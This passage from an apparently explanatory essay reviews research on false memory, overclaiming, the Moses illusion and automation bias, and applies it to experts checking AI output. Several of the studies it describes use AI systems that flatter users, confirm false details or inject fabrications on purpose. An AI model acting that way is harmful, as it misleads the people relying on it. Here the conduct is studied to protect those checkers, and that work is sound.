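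People's sense of what is plausible can also change. In 2001, Mazzoni, Loftus and Kirsch tried to persuade students who had thought it implausible that they might have witnessed a demonic possession as children. Some students read short articles suggesting that possession was more common than people suppose. They were later told, falsely, that their answers to a questionnaire about fears suggested they had probably seen one. These students came to rate the event as more plausible and more likely to have happened to them. Mazzoni and colleagues proposed that false memories develop in three steps. A person must first find an event plausible and then come to believe that it happened to them before they can mistake their thoughts and images of it for memories.

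Believing that something happened is different from remembering it. People are sure that they were born, for example, but do not remember it. The difference matters a great deal in court, because a witness is supposed to report what they remember. It matters much less when a specialist is checking an AI system's output. If she thinks "I suppose I must have decided that", she will approve the sentence whether or not she can picture herself deciding it.

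In *The Effect of Plausibility and Suggested Event Frequency*, Moldoveanu, Shahvaroughi and colleagues (2026) came close to this situation by misinforming people about their own earlier answers. First, 855 people rated whether they had experienced each of 20 events. A week later, 103 of them, who had reported neither of two target events, received a survey suggesting that they had reported five experiences, four real and one false. When the survey suggested that the false event had happened once, up to 52% came to believe in it if it was plausible and 10% if it was implausible, according to PsyPost's *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails*. Plausibility made no reliable difference when the survey suggested that the event had happened repeatedly. Nor did it reliably affect how strongly people said they remembered the event, which fits the idea that plausibility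 acts mainly on belief. Asking people to imagine the event had no significant effect, so the study does not support imagination inflation.

People can falsely remember doing things that would be implausible in everyday life. In *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?* (2006), researchers took people on a campus walk and had them perform or imagine ordinary actions, such as checking a drinks machine for change, and bizarre ones, such as proposing to it. Two weeks later, people falsely remembered performing both kinds after imagining them only once. But they had performed some bizarre actions on the walk, so another one was not out of place there. People may judge a suggestion by whether it fits the particular occasion, such as a long meeting in March at which the group made all sorts of decisions.

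### How often people accept a suggested past

The best-known method for creating a false memory is to tell someone that a relative remembers the event. An early participant, a boy named Chris, falsely remembered being rescued in a mall by a man he described as fairly old and balding, with glasses and a blue flannel shirt. When the researchers told him that one of his memories was false and asked him to guess which, he picked a real one. Loftus and Pickrell then ran the "lost in the mall" study with 24 people in 1995. A relative of each person supplied three true childhood events, and the researchers added a false one about getting lost. About 25% of the participants came to remember the false event, fully or in part.

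That is only six people, so the rate could easily have been much higher or lower. In 2023, Murphy and colleagues published a preregistered replication, meaning that they had committed to a plan of analysis beforehand. Of the 123 participants, 35% reported a false memory. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, report that Scoboria's group rescored eight implantation studies, with 423 participants in total, by a common standard and found false memories in 30.4% of cases. In another 23%, people accepted the event to some degree without remembering it. The rate of false memories rose to 46.1% when the suggestion included true details about the person and the researchers asked them to imagine the event but did not show them a photograph of it.

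Other researchers think these figures are too high, and the dispute is mostly about what counts as a false memory. Someone who is told they got lost as a child may say they sort of remember crying. They may be remembering the suggested event, guessing what a lost child would do, or recalling another time they got lost, which is common. One group of critics reviewed the implantation studies and scored belief, the experience of remembering, and confidence separately. They concluded that about 47% of participants had some experience of remembering the suggested event, but only about 15% had a full memory of it.

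The most relevant figure for a checker is probably Scoboria's combined rate of 53%, which includes both false memories and mere acceptances, since either would be enough for someone to let a false statement stand. But these studies usually involved several interviews and an account attributed to a family member. One sentence in a draft puts much less pressure on the reader, although an assistant that seems to have kept a record of every conversation may have some of a relative's authority.

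### Defending a choice one did not make

The closest laboratory match to an assistant that misreports a user's decisions comes from experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on three of the fifteen trials used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they explained why they had preferred the face they had just rejected, and some mentioned features that only that face had, such as earrings.

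The same trick works on opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave people a paper survey about moral questions, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements they had rated. When participants discussed their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal. Many argued fluently for the opposite of their original answers.

Altered answers can change what people remember afterwards, so indifference to a stranger's face or reluctance to accuse an experimenter of cheating may not fully explain why people miss the changes. In *Memory Blindness*, Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues (2016) showed people a slideshow of a crime and asked them to report details of it. The researchers later showed them their own reports with some answers changed. Most people did not notice, and when they took the memory test again, their answers had shifted towards the altered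 versions. An AI assistant that wrongly summarises what a user told it last week similarly gives the user an altered version of their own account.

These experiments fit the plausibility hypothesis less well. In the study of faces, people were no better at catching a switch when the two women looked very different. If plausibility made people accept a false choice, switches between similar faces should have been harder to catch. People may not compare the photograph they receive with a memory of their choice at all. They may assume that it is the one they picked, because it nearly always is. A specialist who reads "as you decided in March" could make the same assumption about the decision, which would be closer to automation bias than to false recognition.

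### What chatbots add

Chan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could distort memory more than a written survey. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Everyone except a control group then answered 25 questions, five of which were misleading. One of these asked about a security camera near the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. One group answered the questions in a written survey, a second answered them to a scripted chatbot, and a third answered them to a chatbot that used a language model, which the researchers had instructed to agree with whatever people answered. If someone said yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot told them they were correct, praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle.

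Everyone then took a memory test and repeated it a week later. The table shows how many of the five false details people accepted on average.

| How people answered questions about the video | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with a language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

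The agreeable chatbot induced the most false memories, and the people who used it were about twice as confident in theirs as the control group was. After a week, the gap in false memories between the two groups had shrunk from about 26 percentage points to 16, because the control group had acquired more. The test did not show whether people remembered a car or simply believed a police chatbot that mentioned one.

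Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, tested memory of documents rather than crimes, which is closer to a checker's work. They had 180 people read a short article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Each person then did one of five things: nothing further, read an honest or a misleading AI summary of the article, or discuss it with an honest or a misleading chatbot. The misleading versions mixed a few false points with true ones. Finally, people saw fifteen points, five of which were not in the original article, and said which ones had appeared in it.

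People who had talked to the misleading chatbot falsely remembered the most points and correctly remembered the fewest. The misleading summary had a smaller effect. The researchers say in their abstract that it increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. With 36 people in each condition, a modest effect of the summary would have been easy to miss. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot were also less sure of their memories than those in the other AI conditions, the opposite of the result in the robbery study. A checker that unsure would have good reason to reopen the article, but the participants could not.

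Altered pictures have a similar effect. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment by much the same team. In it, 200 people looked at 24 images and later saw either the same images again or versions that AI had edited or animated. Those who saw videos made from edited images had about twice as many false memories of the originals as those who saw the originals again.

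### Who wrote what

In all the chatbot experiments so far, people misremembered something that the researchers had shown them. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested whether people remember their own part in work done with an AI in *The AI Memory Gap*. They asked 184 people to come up with five ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then to write a sentence about each idea. People used a chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences. About a week later, they reread the sentences and said whether the idea and the wording had come from themselves or from working with the chatbot. The table shows the estimated share of correct answers.

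| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With chatbot | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With chatbot | With chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The second row is the worrying one because people who had taken an idea from the chatbot and written it up themselves later claimed the idea as their own more often than not, which is worse than chance. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 and was practically the same whether they were right or wrong. They probably made this mistake because they remembered the effort of writing the sentence and took it as a sign that they had thought of the idea too.

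Zindulka and colleagues also used a statistical model that separates memory from guessing. They estimated that when people recognised an item, they remembered where the idea had come from only 39% of the time, against 62% for the wording. Otherwise they guessed, leaning slightly towards themselves for ideas and towards the chatbot for wording. So if an assistant wrongly told the specialist that the age limit had been her idea, there is a fair chance she would have no memory to contradict it.

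The researchers mixed in 20 sentences that the participants had never seen. People wrongly claimed to have worked on 18% of those about unfamiliar problems and 39% of those about problems they had worked on. The second figure is surprisingly high because the researchers had put distinctive invented names in those sentences, such as "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp" for collecting plastic from the sea, to make them unlike anything the participants had written. Some people instead took the names as evidence that the chatbot had helped them, which gave them a reason to accept the fabrications.

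These participants were members of the public working on everyday problems. None of these experiments on imagination, suggested events, switched choices and chatbots compared experts with non-experts. Expertise could plausibly help, because a specialist may remember her reasons for a decision and notice that a false account of it contradicts them. But people in Zindulka's study could reject many of the unfamiliar items because they had never worked on the problem. A specialist who has spent twenty years on kidney reviews can rarely reject a claim about another kidney review on that basis.

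## Tests with invented terms and false premises

Other experiments are closer to a checker's job because they test what people know, or whether they can tell if something is right, instead of what they remember from a list. Some use things that do not exist. Malina (2025), in *WSB’s Stav Atir Explains Why We Claim to Know the Unknowable*, an article for the Wisconsin School of Business, invites readers to consider the rich flavour of Barjolet cheese, then reveals that there is no such cheese. Psychologists call claiming to know such things overclaiming. Invented items are easy to score because nobody, however expert, can know them.

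### Feeling like an expert

The best-known work on overclaiming and expertise is *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), by Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning. In the first study, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Twelve were real, such as "inflation" and "home equity", but the researchers had made up the other three: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit" (Association for Psychological Science, *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*). People who thought they knew more about finance claimed to know more about the made-up terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

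Atir's team suspected that invented terms feel familiar because they resemble real words. Fradera (2015), in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, gives the example of someone who knows the words "metabolic", "retrograde" and "complex", and so feels they have seen "meta-toxin" and "retroplex" before. A simpler possibility is that people guess what a term means and count that as knowing a little about it. "Annualized credit", for example, sounds like something a bank might print on a statement. A checker could let a fabrication through for either reason.

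The second study covered several subjects, including biology, philosophy and literature. People overclaimed most in the subjects they thought they knew best, even after the researchers controlled for how knowledgeable they felt in general. This gives some support to the idea that the same person accepts more fabrications inside their field than outside it. But the study compared subjects by how well people thought they knew them, which may differ from how well they actually did.

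People might also overclaim just to look clever. To test this, the researchers warned 49 people that some of the terms they were about to see were fictitious, which gave anyone who wanted to impress a reason to spot the fakes. The warning made people more willing to say they had never heard of a term. But those who thought they knew the subject well still overclaimed more than the rest, so a general warning to specialists that AI systems invent things may not reduce this tendency.

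In the last study, the researchers varied how expert people felt by randomly assigning them an easy quiz about famous American cities, a hard quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. People who took the easy quiz rated their knowledge of American geography more highly than the other two groups, and were more likely to claim familiarity with invented places such as Cashmere, Oregon. A few of them may have been thinking of the real Cashmere in neighbouring Washington. All three groups recognised the real places on the list, but these included Philadelphia, which is too famous to show whether the easy quiz also made people more likely to claim familiarity with real places they barely knew.

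Fradera's headline warns about "experts", which goes beyond these results. The researchers used an easy quiz to change perceived expertise, or how much people believe they know, without making anyone an expert in geography. An organisation that picks checkers by their training is trying to select for tested expertise, or how much they actually know.

### What real knowledge does

In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) combined the results of 17 of their own studies, compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and ran an experiment that manipulated how much people knew. People who knew more about a topic overclaimed less. Knowledge reduced overclaiming most when people also thought of themselves as experts, which is when they are most prone to it.

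The 2015 and 2024 results can both be true, as some hypothetical percentages show. Each percentage is the share of nonexistent terms that a given type of person claims to know.

| | Think they know little | Think they know a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Know little** | 20% | 45% |
| **Know a lot** | 18% | 30% |

Either row shows the 2015 finding that people who think they know a lot overclaim more. Either column shows the 2024 finding that people who really know a lot overclaim less, with a much larger drop in the right-hand column.

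People who know a lot usually think that they do, so specialists could overclaim more than outsiders even though knowledge reduces overclaiming in both columns of the table. Suppose 80% of the people in each row judge themselves correctly. Those who know a lot then claim 27.6% of the invented terms on average, and those who know little claim 25%, because so many more of the first group feel expert. If half the people in each row thought they knew a lot, the figures would be 24% and 32.5%.

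Comparisons of real experts with novices are the best guide to whether expertise protects people in these tests, and the experts do better. But Atir and colleagues call the protection "modest", and it may not be equally strong in every profession.

They also found that people who knew more made these judgements more automatically, and that this was associated with fewer false feelings of familiarity. People who knew less were more likely to deliberate, and may have convinced themselves that they recognised terms. This is a little surprising because, in the standard account of source monitoring, slow, careful checking is the remedy for a misleading feeling. Deliberation probably helps when a person has relevant facts to retrieve, but someone who has none and keeps asking themselves whether they have heard of "annualized credit" may only make the term feel more familiar.

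A little teaching can make people more likely to claim knowledge of invented terms, which is the opposite of the effect of real expertise. In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, Atir and Dunning (2025) found that students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed more familiarity with bogus finance terms than students who had taken a control class. The finance students were also more confident that they could answer questions about those terms, even with incentives. Atir and Dunning found the same thing with a class on psychology and law.

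These students got worse even though they had presumably learned some finance. The invented table shows how this could happen. A student who goes from knowing little and feeling ignorant to knowing a lot and feeling expert moves from 20% to 30%, but one whose confidence grows faster than their knowledge ends up nearer 45%. An organisation that can't find enough specialists, and so gives generalists a short course in the subject before they check AI output, might want to find out whether their confidence has grown faster than their knowledge.

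### The company an invented term keeps

Overclaiming also depends on the real items around the fake one. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning reported seven studies of this in 2025, summarised in their journal's newsletter (OBHDP, 2025). People were more likely to claim knowledge of invented finance terms, such as "reversed index", when they saw them beside well-known terms like "bond" and "debt" than beside obscure ones like "hurdle rate". The researchers argue that people who recognise the real terms infer that they know the topic, and therefore that they must know the invented term too.

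An invented reference usually appears in much the same way, in a list of real ones. If the kidney specialist from earlier recognises ten of the eleven studies in her AI summary, she has good evidence that she knows this literature, and may more readily feel that she knows the eleventh. In this respect, a mostly accurate summary is more dangerous to a specialist than a poor one. A tax lawyer would recognise none of the studies, so he would have no such reason to feel that he knew the invented one.

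The specialist could equally conclude that the study probably does not exist, because she knows this literature and does not know the study. People in Gentner and Collins's experiment found such reasoning convincing when they judged someone else's memory, but the overclaiming studies suggest that people do not reliably apply it to themselves. People who believe they are experts could draw either conclusion, and a faint sense of familiarity may be enough to lead them to the wrong one.

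### How sure experts are when they are wrong

A checker who is wrong but unsure can still look up the answer or ask a colleague. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, tested whether experts doubt their wrong answers. They asked experts and non-experts questions in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and had them rate their confidence in each answer. One question, which Dinerstein (2024) quotes in *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’*, was whether a p-value of 0.03 means that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. It does not, though many people who use p-values believe it does.

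The experts were less overconfident than the non-experts overall, and more confident in their correct answers. But they were at least as confident in their wrong answers as the non-experts were in theirs.

Suppose an expert answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and is on average 90% sure when right and 75% sure when wrong. A non-expert answers 50 correctly, and is on average 70% sure when right and 65% sure when wrong. The expert's average confidence is 87%, which is 7 points above their accuracy, and the non-expert's is 67.5%, which is 17.5 points above theirs. The expert makes fewer mistakes and is better calibrated overall, but is more confident on average when wrong.

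This has a fairly innocent explanation. Experts can answer most of the questions that non-experts get wrong through ignorance, so the ones they still miss tend to be those with a convincing wrong answer, such as the p-value question. A psychologist who gets that question wrong may well have learned the mistake from a textbook and repeated it for years, while a layperson is probably guessing.

Han and Dunning also calculated Murphy's resolution, which measures how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the share of right answers at each level of stated confidence and the overall share of right answers. Experts scored low, much like non-experts.

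The highest possible resolution is p × (1 − p), where p is the overall share of right answers. The maximum is therefore 0.25 for someone who gets half the questions right, but only 0.16 for someone who gets 80% right. Experts who match non-experts on this measure are doing somewhat better relative to their maximum.

Dinerstein also reports that when Han and Dunning allowed for how difficult the questions were, the experts' better calibration disappeared and they were more overconfident than members of the public. He was writing a polemic about experts in the COVID-19 pandemic, so he may stress whatever is least flattering to them. If he is right, the finding matters for checking, because a fabrication that fits a specialist's field is a hard question for her. Her confidence would also be a poor guide to which approvals need a second look, since a manager who rechecked only the items she doubted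 would miss many of her mistakes.

### Questions that contain an error

Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. T. D. Erickson and M. E. Mattson demonstrated this "Moses illusion" in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be faulty, but the participants, who knew the relevant facts, still answered 52% of the faulty ones as if nothing were wrong. The illusion was stronger when the wrong name was closer in meaning to the right one, and nobody was fooled when the question named Nixon instead. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) also attributes the error to how closely the two words are related. These results are good evidence for the fit reading, that everyone accepts falsehoods more readily when they fit what they know.

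People do not seem to make the mistake out of politeness or laziness. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, and told them to choose "can't say" for any unanswerable question. The students chose "can't say" for 11% of the sound questions and 39% of the faulty ones, and gave the "Moses" answer to 49% of the faulty ones. Some of these errors must have come from ignorance, since other students from the same population knew the key facts only about 70% of the time. In later experiments, offering money for correct answers reduced the errors only slightly.

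Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tried the method on people with more training. They asked graduate students in biology and history to watch for errors while answering questions from both subjects. One history question was "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" The forty-niners were looking for gold. A biology question was about how many atoms of oxygen water contains besides its two atoms of helium, which should be hydrogen.

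Biology students were less likely than history students to answer the faulty biology questions, and the pattern reversed for history, according to an article in The Conversation. Students were also less likely to repeat errors from their own field later. This is a very clean comparison, because a general difference in care or intelligence would have helped one group with both subjects.

Still, the students missed some errors in their own fields, even when Cantor and Marsh printed the wrong word in bold and underlined it. A biology student who missed "helium" presumably saw the bold word and knew what water is made of. Cantor and Marsh conclude that even experts sometimes judge truth by shortcuts instead of retrieving what they know. A review tool that highlights doubtful phrases may therefore get a specialist to look at the right words without noticing what is wrong with them.

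### Knowing something and not using it

Psychologists call this failure to use what one knows "knowledge neglect". Fazio's group also found it in research on repetition, reporting in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repeated falsehoods seemed truer even to people who knew better. Stories can have a similar effect. The article in The Conversation describes experiments in which researchers knew beforehand which facts each person knew, and people picked up false information from stories just as often when it contradicted something they knew as when it did not.

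Even in the fluency-first model, which Fazio's data favoured, people still use some of what they know. Knowledge plays a larger role in newer experiments. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* used plausible falsehoods, while *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) added some that were obviously wrong. In its first experiment, 198 people judged 120 statements, half of which they had already seen. Repetition raised acceptance of true statements by 0.37 standard deviations, plausible falsehoods by 0.25 and implausible ones by 0.17. A model in which people consult their knowledge first fitted these results well, unlike the fluency-first model.

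In the second experiment, 126 students saw a short cue before each statement. Before the claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, some read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Students were much better at telling true statements from false ones after a helpful cue than after an irrelevant one, although the effect of repetition stayed about the same size. The helpful cue made relevant knowledge easier to retrieve. Specialists who miss an error may similarly need a prompt more than further training, provided that the prompt brings the right fact to mind, which bold type on "helium" did not always do.

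### Contradicting a fact or adding one

The experiments with invented terms and those with faulty questions test different things. A biologist usually catches the error in "two atoms of helium" because it contradicts a fact they know. With an invented term such as "annualized credit", there is no such fact to check against, so a person can only notice that they don't know the term and then decide whether that means anything.

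Neither set of results supports the idea that experts are easier to fool than outsiders. Biology students caught more errors about biology than historians did, and experts in medicine and developmental psychology overclaimed less than novices. People who were more confident than their knowledge justified did worst, such as students who had just taken an introductory class. Choosing checkers by testing their knowledge, rather than relying on their own account of it, would partly guard against this overconfidence.

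The inside-versus-outside reading is better supported, but only for falsehoods that add something new. Cantor and Marsh's students did better inside their own fields, while people in the 2015 overclaiming study did worse in the subjects they thought they knew. The overclaiming result is more relevant to fabricated references, because an invented Danish registry study is more like the invented term "annualized credit" than the false premise about helium in water. The kidney specialist would probably claim to recognise more invented kidney studies than invented tax cases. But she might approve just as many of the tax cases, because the real ones would be unfamiliar to her too.

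## Trials in which experts check work in their own field

In several trials, experts have checked drafts, abstracts or scans from their own field, some of which were wrong. Most of the experts were doctors.

### Choosing between a real result and an altered one

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues describe BrainBench, a test that involves no AI advice. It uses 200 Journal of Neuroscience abstracts from 2023. For each one, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but different results. The writers changed as little as they could, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning "decreases" into "increases" wherever it appeared. The altered version had to be false but coherent, so that no other sentence revealed the change.

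171 neuroscientists, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, looked at pairs of versions of an abstract and chose the one they thought was real. They were right 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the abstract, the figure was 66.2%. Fifteen language models of the time, including versions of Llama 2 and Falcon, averaged 81.4%. Luo and colleagues used each model to calculate how predictable the text of each version was, and counted the more predictable version as the model's choice, rather than asking it to choose.

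A person who must pick one of two versions can't be lenient or strict, so the score reflects sensitivity alone. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory,

d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

which gives 0.48 for the neuroscientists and 1.26 for the models. Someone with a d′ of 0.48 who saw one abstract at a time, and had no leaning either way, would accept about 60% of the real abstracts and 40% of the altered ones. That is about as poor as the invented checker, described earlier, whom a stricter standard would hardly help.

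The BrainBench score probably understates how well neuroscientists check work, because the test also measures prediction. Someone who has not read the study has to predict its result, and even a good forecaster will be wrong when the result is surprising, because the altered abstract then fits the field better than the real one. A checker at work, by contrast, can usually find the paper and read it.

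Surprising results can't explain all the errors, though, because the models did much better on the same abstracts. The models' scores fell a long way when Luo and colleagues gave them only the sentences with the altered results, so the background and methods must contain useful clues about the results. The neuroscientists had those clues too. The models had also trained on far more neuroscience than anyone could read, although Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised these abstracts.

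Greater expertise seems to have helped a little, but this comparison was among neuroscientists and relied on their own sense of how expert they were. All the altered abstracts were written to fit the field, so it is unknown whether the same people would have caught more of them if they had fit less well. The neuroscientists were right more often when they were more confident in their choice, which is more encouraging than what Han and Dunning found about experts' confidence.

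Luo and colleagues also had GPT-4 alter 100 abstracts, using long instructions and some human quality control. Eight of its versions matched the human-altered ones word for word, and the results with the two sets were similar. AI systems could therefore already produce coherent false findings of this kind in 2023.

### Planted errors in journal manuscripts

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) tested whether journal reviewers find planted errors, which are mistakes that researchers put into material on purpose. The researchers sent the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method, to 607 people who reviewed for the BMJ, a general medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a journal had accepted the papers before the researchers weakened them, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each one.

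Reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, missing about 70%. They most often caught biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Short training courses between the papers made little difference. A later Cochrane review of ten studies likewise concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

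Some reviewers may have noticed more flaws than they reported, because someone who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list eight others. A flaw in method is also different from a fabrication, since a paper can truthfully describe a badly designed study. The result is still a useful baseline, because experts were missing most of the serious errors in manuscripts long before AI systems wrote manuscripts. A high miss rate for AI drafts therefore does not show, on its own, that AI made the checkers careless.

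### Doctors checking drafted replies

Many health systems now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and in 2025 Biro and colleagues tested doctors on this task. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each saw 18 messages with AI-generated drafts, which they could edit before "sending".

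Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four of the drafts. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

Four of the AI's drafts contained errors, and between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, according to epocrates. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

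For each error, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the draft unedited. At least 65% missed the error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in or only partly dealt with it. An organisation that treats edits as proof of careful review would have counted these physicians as careful reviewers.

Two of the errors fit the hypothesis well. The vaccination guidance had once been correct, so some of the physicians had presumably given the same advice themselves. A stomach bug is also a much more common cause of illness in children than ketoacidosis. But the physicians missed the four errors at nearly the same rate, including the misspelling, which did not particularly fit their experience. With four errors and 20 people, the trial could reveal only a very large difference.

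Nobody in the trial wrote replies without AI, so it can't show how many errors the drafts caused. No nurses or laypeople checked the drafts, either. The researchers suspect that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were sound. That would fit Schmidt and Heck's finding that people relied more on repetition when they expected most statements to be true.

### Wrong answers with citations

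Citations let a checker compare an answer with its source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how physicians use them. They gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, along with the passages it cited. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The researchers did not mention in the invitation that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

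CORA raised the physicians' accuracy over 736 decisions from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they thought no cited passage supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 (34.8%) where they thought at least one did.

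A passage that seemed to support CORA's advice also made physicians more willing to take the advice when it was good, so it helps to separate how well they told good advice from bad (sensitivity) from how readily they accepted advice in general (criterion). The table covers cases in which either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first. The last two columns are calculated from Chanda and colleagues' counts.

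| Did a citation seem to support CORA? | Adopted right advice | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9% | 65.2% | 0.34 | −0.56 |
| No | 34.0% | 8.0% | 0.99 | +0.91 |

The difference in sensitivity could be due to chance, because it depends on only 48 wrong answers from CORA. The change in criterion is probably too large to be due to chance. A convincing citation seems mainly to make physicians more willing to switch, whether or not they should.

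In the 219 cases the table covers, CORA was right 171 times and the physicians' final answers were right 141 times, so the physicians would have done better by always accepting CORA's answer. Even among the cases where no citation looked supportive, CORA was right in 50 out of 75. A physician who rejects most wrong advice may therefore just be rejecting most advice. That could still be the right policy if switching to a wrong answer does much more harm than missing a correction.

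The citations also may not have caused the switching. The physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and someone already half persuaded may find support in a passage more easily. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign convincing citations to wrong answers. They suggest that a passage about the right disease and the right drug can seem to support an answer without establishing it.

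This resembles the idea that fabrications persuade checkers by fitting what they already believe, but CORA's wrong answers fitted the passages on the screen, not the physicians' beliefs. When a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, physicians abandoned a right answer they had just recorded in 15 of 23 cases. Such apparent evidence may be even more persuasive when the fabrication also agrees with the checker's own view. The trial could not test this because it measured resistance only when the physician had started with a different answer from CORA's.

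### Physicians trained in AI literacy

People who have been taught about the weaknesses of AI systems can still be misled by them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical references. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

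Half the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians given the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the altered ones. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

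Those averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors did harm only in the cases that contained them, the group that received them had a share of correct leading diagnoses nearly 30 percentage points lower in those cases. Untrained physicians might have done worse, but the trial included none, so it could not test whether the course helped.

### Tissue samples and mammograms

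The trials that compare more and less experienced checkers come mainly from medical imaging. The AI systems in those imaging trials give a rating or mark a suspicious area instead of writing text.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of assessments, an expert who had been right the first time accepted a wrong estimate from the AI. Experts might have changed some of these assessments even without AI, because people don't give the same estimate every time. Earlier studies in other medical specialties found rates of 6% to 11% for this kind of error.

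The researchers also modelled each final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate ≈ w₁ × own first estimate + w₂ × AI estimate

The experts gave nearly equal weight to their own first estimate and the AI's suggestion, so someone who first said 30% and then saw the AI suggest 50% would tend to end up at about 40%. Under time pressure, they gave the AI more weight. Time pressure also made the errors from wrong reversals larger, but it did not make wrong reversals more common.

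More experienced experts relied less on the AI, which is an advantage only when the AI is wrong. Experts who had been more confident when working alone also relied on it less, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A checker's confidence may therefore be a sign of independence before they see the AI's answer, but afterwards it may come partly from the AI.

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, an older study, has the clearest comparison by experience. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging, with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes are from RSNA's *AI Bias May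 Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Experience | Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
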